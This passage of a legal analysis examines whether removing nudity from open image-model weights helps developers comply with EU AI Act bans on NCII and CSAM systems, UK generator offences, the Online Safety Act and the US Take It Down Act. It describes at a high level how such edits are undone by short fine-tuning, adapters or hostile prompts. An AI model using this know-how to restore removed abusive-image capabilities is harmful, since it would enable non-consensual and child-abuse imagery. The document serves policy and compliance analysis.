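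Creţu and colleagues expect people who seek CSAM to be especially hard to deter because they already break the law and use sophisticated means to obtain and distribute illegal material. They can share computing costs, and may accept waiting days if generating images seems less risky than obtaining real ones. Some guides now require little technical skill, and some websites adapt a model to a particular person in one click.

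The added difficulty of restoring removed content is therefore a better argument for removal against casual NCII than against organised CSAM offenders. The argument is strongest before anyone publishes a restored version of the model. After that, it depends largely on how easily people can find that version on a hosting site. A developer who relies on this argument should be able to say how long it took for someone to publish restored versions of its previous models.

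## The EU test of reasonable and adequate safeguards

The difficulty of restoring removed content became a legal question in the EU on 2 December 2026, when two new prohibitions began to apply under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them to Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. Parliament had approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, as Stanciuc reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The new provisions don't mention removing content from a model's weights, but a developer could rely on such removal at two points in the safeguards test.

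### What the EU has banned

Article 5(1)(ba), on NCII, covers AI systems that generate or manipulate, without explicit consent, realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns CSAM as a 2011 EU directive defines it, and the material need not show a real child. The hotline network INHOPE points out in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that generators can make such material without starting from a photograph of a child.

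The regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that help courts interpret the binding articles. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts the ban covers: genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these, cartoonish bodies, and nude pictures of nobody identifiable. Many of the bikini pictures from the Grok episode would therefore fall outside the ban. The list is close to the six explicit categories that some researchers count with NudeNet, so a test score that also counts feet, armpits and bellies is much weaker evidence for a regulator.

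Removing nudity from a model goes further than the ban, since it also blocks nude pictures of invented adults and of people who agreed. Recital 14 justifies the prohibitions as a closely tailored limit on freedom of expression, so a regulator would find it hard to demand that every image model be unable to produce nudes. A developer may still choose to remove nudity, because no edit to the weights can block nude pictures only of people who did not consent.

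In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) objects that the EU now regulates what technology can create as well as what people may spread. This is partly right, but under recital 12 companies may still develop the capability. The ban applies when they release a system that has it without adequate safeguards.

Article 5(1a) sets out when a release is unlawful. Let I mean that making the banned material is the system's intended purpose. Let F mean that the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification. P means that safeguards reliably prevent that outcome, and C means that safeguards correct observed or reported misuse. The release is unlawful if:

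I or [F and not (P and C)]

A developer with a lawful purpose can argue either that the released model doesn't reproducibly make the material, or that the developer has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and corrects misuse. Removing the content from the weights could support either argument. If removal stops the model from reproducibly making the material, the developer has no duty of correction under this provision. If an authority instead treats removal as a safeguard, the developer must also correct misuse, and an edit made before release can't respond to misuse that people report later.

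Article 5(1a) lists a system's training and capabilities among the factors that can make an outcome foreseeable. Removal changes both, so the developer can argue that foreseeability should be judged on the edited model. But recital 12 treats data cleaning and refusal training as safeguards, even though both shape the weights before release, and an authority could classify removal the same way. The developer's argument is good when an edit removes almost all of the content. Most published tests have found only partial removal, and in those cases the authority would examine the safeguards anyway.

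### Intended purpose

A service that advertises undressing people without their consent fails the test outright. A tool for making intimate pictures with the subject's agreement can be lawful, but under recital 12 its distribution should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A website can do this but a model file on a home computer can't, so it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully release an open-weight model meant for realistic nudes of real people.

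The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including in instructions and advertising. The developer in the example release presents the model as a general image generator, and removing nudity supports that description. The modifier's purpose depends on how they present the altered file. If they advertise it for undressing people, the purpose is plain. If they advertise it for adult art with invented characters, they may pass this part of the test, but the model still has no safeguard against nude pictures of real people.

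### A foreseeable and reproducible outcome

After the Grok episode, a developer whose model generates images of nude people can't easily claim that nobody foresaw the misuse. "Reproducible" is harder to interpret because the regulation doesn't specify how often a result must recur. The word suggests that users can get the result again by similar means, which excludes an image that nobody can recreate.

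The test is easy to apply in some cases. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Seven of them undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt.

Edited models are harder to judge. Before Farashah and colleagues removed nudity from FLUX.1 dev, a user needed three attempts for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one picture that NudeNet flags. After the edit, the user needed 24 attempts, which take about two minutes at five seconds each. The developer could point to the 82 percent reduction in flagged pictures, and a regulator could reply that a result anyone can get in two minutes is reproducible. The flagged share would have to fall from 12.2 to 0.1 percent before reaching the same 95 percent chance took just over four hours.

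These rates measure nudity, but the NCII ban also requires an identifiable person. A user can specify one by typing a famous name into a text-to-image model or by giving an editing model a photograph. The CSAM ban doesn't require an identifiable person, so a model that can draw both children and nude adults is a problem even if it can't produce anyone's likeness from a name. Models readily combine what they have learned separately, so a developer can foresee this risk without having seen an example.

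### Significant technical modification

For an open-weight model, the legal value of removal depends largely on the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification". If retraining counts as significant modification, the developer is not responsible under this test for what people obtain by retraining. If it doesn't, hardly any open model that can be retrained this way would pass, because no published edit or filter has been shown to withstand determined retraining.

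The new paragraphs of Article 5 don't define the phrase. An authority could judge a change by the time, cost and skill it takes. By that measure, the fine-tuning that cancelled most of the effect of filtering out children looks minor, because it took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. Or the authority could look at the kind of change. Training a model on a new collection of sexual images alters the weights and restores an ability that the developer had suppressed, which is arguably significant however quickly it is done.

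Judging a safeguard by the kind of change that undoes it fits recital 12 better than judging it by effort alone. The recital mentions open-source releases when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, so legislators evidently assumed that some open releases would be lawful. A test of effort alone would rule out nearly all models that can draw people. The best objection is that the ban exists to protect victims, and a safeguard that someone can undo in 15 minutes protects them poorly. This objection becomes more persuasive as software lets people fine-tune models with a single click.

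A new prompt doesn't modify the system at all. Switching off a separate filter means changing a setting or deleting a few lines of code, which is hard to call significant. A runtime filter supplied with an open model therefore deserves little credit, even though recital 12 lists such filters. Removal does better than a filter under the legal test, because a user has to change a well-edited model's weights or add new ones to get nudity back.

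Ready-made adapters are a difficult case because somebody else has done the training and the user only loads a file. Article 5(1a) concerns what the system would need to make the material, which suggests that the training counts no matter who did it. But an authority might say that a developer who knows of a popular undressing adapter can foresee that people will load it, and should at least report it to the host.

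The developer's position is weakest when harmless fine-tuning restores the removed content. In the tests, fine-tuning on dog photographs brought nudity back in a model edited with Co-Erasing, while a model edited with SHACE resisted this much better. A developer who publishes a model for others to customise can foresee such training and would struggle to call it a significant modification. An edit that survives harmless training therefore has legal value even if deliberate retraining would defeat it.

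### Measures that reliably prevent the outcome

Recital 12's examples of safeguards are data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for reporting and acting on misuse. The recital introduces them with "could include", so the list is open and a developer may also rely on removing content from a model's weights. Removal limits what the weights can produce, as data cleaning does, and changes how a finished model responds to a request, as refusal training does. An authority that counts those two measures toward compliance has no obvious reason not to count removal.

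Most of the other examples suit hosted services. A developer can't, for instance, detect abuse on a computer it has no connection to. An open model's licence can still restrict its use, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that open-source licensors may include reasonable, safety-oriented limits. A developer can therefore forbid NCII without losing the benefits the AI Act gives open-source models. But if Kamachee and colleagues are right that such terms are effectively unenforceable, they can't reliably prevent misuse.

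Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they both align with the state of the art and demonstrably either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood "in each specific case". Using the latest method isn't enough if the model still makes the material.

The state of the art in removal changes quickly and depends on the model. On one newer autoregressive model, Unified Concept Editing slightly increased explicit nudity. A developer who chose that method for a similar model because it worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably fail both conditions.

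An authority might also compare removal with what a developer could achieve by combining safeguards, as Black Forest Labs does, and removal alone could then fall short of the state of the art. The developer might answer that the technical reports for ten popular open video models mentioned no post-training suppression. But this is evidence of common practice, and "state of the art" usually means something more demanding.

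To show that a safeguard works "demonstrably", the developer needs test results for the file it published. The tests should include hostile prompts, because recital 12 takes account of foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. Concept ablation lost nearly all its effect on hostile prompts, so a developer who reported only its score on ordinary prompts would omit the most relevant evidence.

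Article 5(1a) and recital 12 set slightly different standards. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, while the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A recital can guide how an article is interpreted but can't override it. A court could reconcile the two standards by treating a low enough likelihood as reliable prevention, but it would still have to decide how low is enough.

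### Correcting a model after release

Article 5(1a) also requires safeguards that correct observed or reported misuse. A hosted service can do this by blocking a prompt or replacing the model. For other releases, corrective measures should be reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)", according to recital 12.

A developer can't edit copies on other people's computers, but it can edit the official file again, withdraw the old version from its own pages, warn companies that use the model in their products, and ask hosts to take down altered copies. Removal is useful because the fastest methods take less than a minute, although testing the result takes much longer. A developer who learns that a certain prompt gets past the edit could soon publish a better version.

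Releasing a new version with the content removed would protect the people who use that version, such as the customers of a company that keeps its app up to date. It would do little to stop people who want to generate nudity, because they can keep the old file. The same limit applies to models released before the ban. Companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). A developer could replace an old official download by then, but not the copies people already had.

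The allowance for open-source releases could tempt developers to give up control of a model and then claim that they can't correct it. But recital 12 mentions the release strategy only in relation to correction. For prevention, it requires measures to be reasonable for the specific system, with no separate allowance for open-source releases. An authority could therefore accept that a developer can do little after an open release and, for that reason, expect stronger evidence of prevention beforehand.

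### Whether bare weights are an AI system

Article 5 applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. A recital in the original 2024 Act describes a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that view, a developer who publishes only weights hasn't released a system, so the new bans don't apply. Alexandersson says it isn't self-evident that the bans cover distributing weights.

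The Commission also distinguishes systems from models in its draft guidelines on Article 50, which covers the labelling of AI-made content. Conventus Law reports that under these guidelines, the labelling duties apply to systems and the documentation duties in Article 53 apply to models. One product can be subject to both sets of duties.

There are still good arguments for treating many open releases as systems. Developers usually publish code, settings and often a demonstration page along with the weights. Recital 12 also implies that an AI system can be released as open source. And if bare weights were exempt, developers could escape the ban by leaving out the interface and the filter, which would make the public less safe. A careful developer wouldn't rely on the distinction unless it published only the weights, and even then an authority might disagree.

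Even if bare weights fall outside Article 5, removal can matter to a company that builds them into an app. In *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explained that a company which integrates a general-purpose model without modifying it has to meet only the obligations for AI systems. Those obligations now include the bans on NCII and CSAM systems, so the company has a reason to choose a model with such content removed and to ask the developer for test results.

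The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models wouldn't fill the gap. According to EU Reporter (2025), the Commission's guidelines apply them to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and were trained with more than 10²³ operations. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 processor-hours to train, according to its model card. At a peak rate of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. Real training often runs at less than half the peak rate, which would put the model below the threshold. Larger models will exceed it, but most of the duties they would then face concern documentation and copyright.

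### When a modifier becomes responsible

A person who develops a system, or has it developed, becomes its provider by placing it on the market or putting it into service under their own name. Alexandersson applies this to anyone who fine-tunes an open model, or makes an adapter for it, to undress people. Köver similarly writes that a person who deliberately changes an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has made a new system and is liable for it.

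That is a sensible result, but the new paragraphs of Article 5 don't state it. The AI Act's explicit rule for transferring responsibility is in Article 25 and covers high-risk systems. Under it, the original provider stops being the provider of the changed system and may have to tell the new provider about known limitations and failures. For the bans on NCII and CSAM systems, responsibility depends on the Act's general definitions. Whoever modifies a system can become liable for the altered version, while the developer remains liable for the original.

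Someone who modifies a model might fall outside the ban in two ways. First, the ban may cover only complete systems. Alexandersson doubts that it covers bare weights but considers it illegal to share an undressing adapter. Those views are hard to reconcile, since an adapter is even less of a complete system than a full set of weights. Second, the AI Act defines supplying a system on the market as something done in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a hobbyist who uploads a file anonymously may not be covered.

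Fine-tuning rarely makes someone the provider of a general-purpose model. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. 16 minutes on one processor is far less than that.

An open-source licence protects neither the developer nor the modifier from Article 5. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from the bans in that article. Legislators banned only practices they considered especially harmful, and a tool for making NCII is just as harmful when it is free.

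Article 5(1a) covers users only if they are deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority, and only if their purpose is to make the banned material. Alexandersson concludes that anyone who makes a nude picture of another person at home without consent directly breaches the Act. This is doubtful, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Conventus Law reports a narrow reading of that exception for deepfakes that affect public debate, but a picture of a classmate would rarely affect it. National criminal law is more likely to apply, as Alexandersson also says.

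### The example release with and without removal

Suppose the developer publishes its model's weights with code and a demonstration page, and an authority therefore treats the release as an AI system. The model can draw children, adults and some famous people. The table applies the test to the original file, first with its ability to draw nudity intact and then with nudity removed.

| Part of the test | Nudity left in | Nudity removed |
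|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Lawful, if the developer presents a general image generator | Lawful, and the edit supports the developer's account |
| Foreseeable and reproducible outcome | Yes, for NCII of famous people and for CSAM | Depends on how often the published file still produces nudity |
| Significant technical modification | None needed | Probably needed if the edit works well; harmless fine-tuning may not count as significant |
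| Reliable prevention | Unlikely with only a licence and a detachable filter | Possible with a current method and good test results |
| Correction | New version and notices to hosts | The same, and a further edit may be quick |

Releasing the model without removing the content is probably unlawful unless the developer has another safeguard that works on a home computer, such as very thorough filtering of the training data. Removal could make the release lawful, but the developer would need low rates of nudity under both ordinary and hostile prompts, evidence that the edit survives harmless fine-tuning, and a plan for dealing with reports. A weak edit would barely improve the developer's legal position.

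The classmate could still be harmed after a lawful release. The third party has trained the model on sexual images, which on the better reading is a significant technical modification, so the developer would not be responsible for the altered version under this test. The third party would be responsible if an authority can identify them and treats their upload as a system on the market. The user would be responsible under criminal law. A host's duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law.

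### Draft guidelines, fines and enforcement

The European Commission published draft guidelines on how the new bans apply on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The guidelines add to its existing ones on prohibited practices. The draft can still change, and even the final version won't bind the courts. Developers of open models would benefit most from a clear final position on short fine-tuning and bare weights, since either point could decide whether the developer in the example release has broken the law.

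The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The percentage figure is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €700,000.

National authorities and the AI Office, a body within the Commission, share enforcement. The AI Office generally has sole responsibility when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. It would probably supervise a large developer that releases its own image system, while a national authority would usually deal with an unrelated company that modifies the model. The AI Office can also make a company's commitments binding. If a developer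 under investigation offered to remove nudity from its next release, the AI Office could hold it to that promise.

The European Commission says that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so victims don't have to wait for an authority to act on its own initiative. In Germany the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks. According to Köver, it has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work.

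Authorities also have more obvious targets than a developer whose edit was incomplete. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. One day is too short to judge enforcement. But those sites fail the test on intended purpose alone, so an authority could bring cases against them without deciding how much removal is enough.

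## UK offences and online safety duties

The UK has created two criminal offences that depend mainly on the purpose for which someone made, adapted or supplied a tool. By contrast, a developer can break the EU ban because its system foreseeably makes abusive images, even if the developer never wanted that. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires companies that run certain internet services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Removing content from a model's weights could be evidence of a lawful purpose in a criminal case, and a company could record it as a way of reducing risk under the Act.

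### Two kinds of generator

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts both offences into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 46A covers tools for making CSAM. Section 66I covers tools for making "purported intimate images", which look like photographs or films of a real adult in an intimate state.

| | CSAM generators (section 46A) | Intimate image generators (section 66I) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
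| Test of purpose | "Made or adapted for use", with no further definition | What a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances |
| Defence of ignorance | Yes, for possession and supply | No |
| Defence of taking precautions | No | Yes, if the person took "all reasonable steps" |
| Longest prison sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Area | Whole UK, through parallel provisions | England and Wales |
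| In force | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Under either section, a "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which includes a file of weights or an adapter. Two doubts about the EU ban don't arise here, because a court needn't decide whether bare weights are an AI system, and a hobbyist who shares a file outside any business can still commit an offence. UK companies can also be liable for what they do abroad.

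### Section 46A: purpose and knowledge

Section 46A makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating CSAM or facilitating its creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The images can be drawings as well as realistic pictures, so a model that produces only cartoons can still be a CSAM generator.

For developers, the most important words are "for use". A general image model may be able to produce CSAM, but its developer made it for other purposes. In its *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The stated targets are offenders who optimise models for CSAM, for example by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The factsheet mentions a web page the IWF found with links to optimised models of 128 named victims.

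A factsheet doesn't bind a court, and section 46A contains no exemption for developers. But the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which has similar wording, supports the government's reading. It defines an offensive weapon partly as an article "made or adapted" to cause injury. An ordinary kitchen knife doesn't meet that part of the definition, although it can injure people.

If courts read section 46A the same way, removal will help show that a developer didn't make the model for CSAM. It will rarely decide a case, because the developer of a general image generator could usually show this without removing anything. Removal would matter more if the developer's advertising or training data had raised doubts about the model's purpose.

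A prosecutor could also use the removal against someone who reverses it. If a modifier restores a model's ability to draw children and combines it with sexual material, the reversal is evidence of what the modifier wanted. Restoring nudity alone is weaker evidence, because the modifier may want only pictures of adults. A modifier who adapted the model only for adult images might not commit the offence, even though the model may still be able to combine nudity with children.

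A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Someone charged with making or adapting it can't use this defence. A developer's published account of removing content from the model might help a person who passed on the file in good faith. It would help less if the file was an altered copy whose name or sample pictures gave cause for suspicion.

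Liability depends on knowing that somebody made or adapted the model for CSAM. A developer who discovers that some prompts get past its edit has learned that the edit is imperfect, but not that the developer is supplying a CSAM generator. Taking reasonable precautions is not a defence, so even an excellent removal wouldn't excuse a person who made a model for CSAM.

Other defences cover police, intelligence and Ofcom work, and people who receive a generator without asking for it and don't keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to test models.

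If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. The same rule applies to people who manage unincorporated associations, which could include some volunteer groups that publish models. A record that a director approved a serious removal effort would be evidence against connivance, but the director would still have to answer for anything else they knew.

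Section 46A was not among the first provisions to take effect. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only certain provisions began on 29 June and that others need further regulations. The official text of 25 August still marked the section as prospective, although ministers may have set a start date since then. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal, but in May the government's factsheet described models optimised to create it as not yet illegal.

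### Section 66I: a reasonable person's view

The intimate image offence has a narrower subject. Under its definition, as reproduced by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person, to be of an adult, and to show that person in an intimate state. A tool that makes nude pictures only of invented people therefore falls outside the offence. If the classmate in the example release looks under 18, the law on CSAM applies instead.

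Under section 66I, a court considers whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the developer made or supplied the tool for creating intimate images. It doesn't need to find that the developer privately wanted people to use the tool that way. The circumstances could include the model's name, advertising, sample pictures and training data, and any content the developer removed.

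Removing nudity from a model is therefore evidence of the developer's purpose. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a developer supplied a model as an intimate image generator after making a serious effort to stop it producing nudity. This defence would be weaker if the developer knew the edit barely worked, or published the unedited version alongside it and promoted that version for explicit pictures.

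When ministers proposed the offence, they wrote that it would capture every intimate image generator, including AI models, whether or not people used it with consent (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). But the words "for use as a generator" may still exclude general models. A developer who leaves nudity in a general model may therefore fail the EU test without committing the UK offence.

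The Act also provides a defence for a person who proves that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent others from using the tool to create intimate images without consent. Removal is plainly a reasonable step, but "all" sets a demanding standard because a prosecutor can point to anything else the developer could reasonably have done. Even the slower edits take only hours, so the time required would be a poor excuse for doing nothing, and it might also be a poor excuse for choosing the quickest edit without testing it.

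Few defendants may be able to rely on removal for this defence. The defence matters only after the prosecution has shown that a reasonable person would see the tool as an intimate image generator. The prosecution should rarely be able to show this for a general model with nudity removed. It could do so for an app built to make nude pictures of real people with their consent, but removing nudity would defeat the app's purpose, so its provider would need reliable consent checks. Removal would be most useful in cases between these two, such as a photo editor that many people are known to use for undressing others.

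This offence doesn't require a developer to know about the misuse, and not knowing is no defence, although what the developer knew may affect which steps were reasonable.

On 15 October 2026, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* gave guidance to police on the offence and its defences. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can't make removing content from a model's weights a safe harbour or change the test a court applies.

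### Protection for hosts

Internet service providers have much the same protection under both offences. The term covers anyone who provides a service over the internet, so it includes a platform that hosts models. A host that stores a user's file doesn't commit either offence if it didn't know the file was a generator when the user uploaded it and it promptly removes or disables the file on finding out. The protection doesn't apply if the uploader acts under the host's authority or control.

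What a host knows and how quickly it acts matter, but the original developer's removal of content matters very little. If someone fine-tunes the model and uploads a version for undressing people in images, the host can't justify continuing to distribute it on the grounds that an earlier version was safe. Knowing about the removal may still help a host recognise an altered version, for instance when an uploader advertises that it restores what the developer took out.

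A host loses this protection when it knows what the file is, whereas section 46A's defence of ignorance also requires that the person had no cause to suspect it. This difference could reward hosts for not looking closely, although courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. A host that runs the altered model on its own computers to make pictures for visitors is doing more than storing a file, so it shouldn't count on this protection.

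### Services under the Online Safety Act

Unlike the criminal offences, which cover tools, the Online Safety Act regulates services. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Act. Its *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists the three main kinds of regulated service: user-to-user services, where people share content or data with each other; search services; and services that publish pornography.

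Providers of user-to-user and search services must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to reduce that risk, and make reporting easy. They have stronger, proactive duties for a list of priority offences. User-to-user services must also manage the risk that people will use them to commit or facilitate those offences. In 2026 the government moved to add creating and requesting non-consensual intimate images to the list, as Hanson and Levitt explain.

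Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (November 2024) explained how these categories apply to AI. A site where people upload chatbots for others to use is a user-to-user service, and the Act treats AI-made pictures that users share like any other user content. The letter doesn't mention downloadable weights, but it defines user-generated content to include "other forms of data" that one user uploads and others can encounter. A site where users upload and download model files is therefore very probably a user-to-user service, even if it never generates a picture itself.

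A model file may not itself be illegal content, since opening it shows only numbers and not an abusive image. A host could still have to act, because an undressing model can help people commit the offence of creating an intimate image without consent. The sample pictures that uploaders often post beside a model are a simpler case, as they can be illegal like any other image.

Civitai, the host that Kamachee and colleagues searched for sexual models, evidently believed the Act applied to it. In a notice copied in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, it told UK visitors that it would block them from 24 July 2025, citing age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. Ofcom accepts that services may block UK visitors instead of protecting them, but points out that people can get around the blocks with virtual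 private networks.

The possible fines help explain the decision. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For any company with revenue below £180 million, the maximum is therefore £18 million. A small host faces a much higher maximum than under the EU's AI Act, which applies the lower of two limits to small companies. Actual fines can be far smaller. In September 2026 Ofcom fined the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for inadequate age checks, plus £30,000 for failing to answer a request on time, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

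### What Ofcom has enforced so far

File-sharing sites, like model hosts, distribute files that other people upload. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) reports that several such sites responded to Ofcom's enforcement programme on CSAM by blocking UK users or adopting hash-matching, which compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abusive ones.

One of these services was Mega's Transfer.it. In April 2026 Ofcom raised concerns about how it assessed and addressed CSAM risk. Mega redid the assessment and introduced a form of hash-matching that also recognises close copies. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom then took no further action. A host that corrects its practices quickly may therefore avoid a formal investigation, but Ofcom expects a working technical measure as well as a better risk assessment.

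Ofcom has since turned to intimate images. Since 30 September 2026, its codes have recommended hash-matching for certain higher-risk services, and on 26 October it opened investigations into an adult image host and a content-sharing service. Both investigations cover the provider's risk assessment and whether it used hash-matching or an alternative. Platforms will also have a new legal duty to remove reported NCII within 48 hours. In November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced further measures against CSAM, which Ofcom sent to the government as draft changes to its codes.

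Removal can't replace any of this. Hash-matching can stop people from reposting a known picture of the classmate, whichever model made it. Removal can stop a model from making a new picture, which hash-matching would miss because the picture's fingerprint isn't in the database yet. A host that only stores models can use hash-matching on its sample images but would need other checks for the model files.

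### Chatbots, image generators and the 2026 changes

The Act doesn't cover all private image generation. Ofcom says a chatbot falls outside the rules if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Earlier in 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok. But Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the DCMS press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

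A website with an image generator that can make pornography must use highly effective age checks. If the company removes that ability, and the site has no sharing or search functions, the third condition means the site can fall outside the Act altogether. The company would need to show that the generator can't make pornography, and it couldn't do so if the edit failed a few times in a hundred.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers power to close the gap. In their letter of 2 March, Hanson and Levitt explain that regulations could require unregulated AI services to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using the services to commit or facilitate priority offences. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on which services to include in the regulations and what to require of them. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators and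 closes on 26 January 2027. *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) reports that the government is considering targeted exemptions. Ministers plan to lay regulations later in 2027.

Even the new power doesn't reach a model running privately on someone's computer. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* reports that the power covers "AI services", meaning internet services capable of producing AI-generated content. Someone who downloads weights and runs them at home isn't using an internet service, so Ofcom has no provider to fine or order to assess risks. The same weights can fall under the law when a company offers them through a website. Regulators can therefore supervise the online services where people get or use models, but leave private use on a home computer to the criminal law.

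### Recording removal in a risk assessment

A company that runs an image generator could list removing content from the model's weights among its measures for reducing risk. None of the measures in Ofcom's 2024 letter involves editing a model, but Ofcom describes its approach to assessing and reducing risk as flexible. The company would need to record which content it had removed, how often the edited model still produced that content under ordinary and hostile prompts, and which other safeguards dealt with what the model still produced. If the law doesn't yet cover its service, the company could do this to prepare for the new regulations.

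Removing content from a model's weights suits a hosted service well because customers can't fine-tune the weights unless the company lets them. But a regulator could reasonably expect the company to check prompts and generated images as well.

A company that builds its service on someone else's model should test the edited model in that service rather than simply repeat the developer's claims about removal. The argument is by analogy with age checks, where Reed Smith notes that the regulated service remains responsible even when another company carries out the check. In September 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Pornhub's owner, Aylo, which had started to rely on signals from Apple for age checks. Ofcom was concerned that Aylo hadn't examined that method carefully enough.

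A model host can also record removal, but it should do so for each version. It might rate the developer's edited file as lower risk and examine altered copies more closely. If it gave every altered copy the same low rating, it would underrate the versions most likely to cause harm.

### The example release in the UK

The developer, which offers a general image model with nudity removed, probably commits neither offence. The removal helps the developer most under section 66I, where a court can consider it among all the circumstances. Offering its own model file for download doesn't make the developer a user-to-user service. Running a demonstration page as well may give it duties now, if people can share pictures or generate pornography there, and perhaps later under the new regulations.

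The modifier's legal position depends on what they adapted the model for. Advertising the altered version as a way to undress people would be strong evidence against them under section 66I, and the developer's earlier removal of content would not give them a defence. A court might decide differently if they adapted the model to make nude pictures of invented adults, particularly if they had taken steps to prevent its use on real people. Under the Online Safety Act, the modifier is a user of the host's service and has no risk-assessment duty.

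The host may have no reason to suspect the altered file at first. Once the classmate's complaint shows that the file is an undressing tool, the host must remove it promptly to keep its protection from prosecution. If the site has links with the UK, the host should also reconsider its risk assessment and look for similar files.

On 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force the offences of creating a purported intimate image of an adult without consent and of asking someone else to create one. The offences apply whether the person uses a private computer or a public website, and a user who makes such an image can't blame the developer for an imperfect edit to the model's weights.

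## US takedown, child abuse material and state laws

The main US federal law on NCII applies only when someone publishes or threatens to publish an image, whereas in England and Wales it is an offence to create a fake intimate image. Federal law on CSAM also covers making and possessing images. Minnesota went further and banned tools that undress people in images, but an appeals court has put that law on hold.

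### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The privacy association IAPP (2026) explains that one part, which took effect immediately, makes it a crime to knowingly publish authentic or synthetic NCII. For a fake picture of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person didn't consent to publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a child.

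The other part imposes duties on "covered platforms", which include most sites where users share content. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to offer people a way to request the removal of NCII. They must take down the picture and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties. A platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

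Neither part depends on what a model can generate. If a social network runs an image generator that can't produce nudity, a stranger can still post a fake nude of the classmate made with another model, and the network must remove it within 48 hours of a request. A competing network whose generator readily produces nudes meets the same duty if it answers every request by that deadline. Removing nudity from the weights might reduce the number of requests, but the network would still have to answer those it receives.

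In the example release, the user commits the federal publication offence only by posting or otherwise sharing the picture online. The developer and the modifier have published model files, which aren't intimate pictures. For the same reason, the host has no duty under this Act to take down the altered model. But if the host lets users post sample pictures beside their models, it is probably a covered platform and must remove any NCII among them on request.

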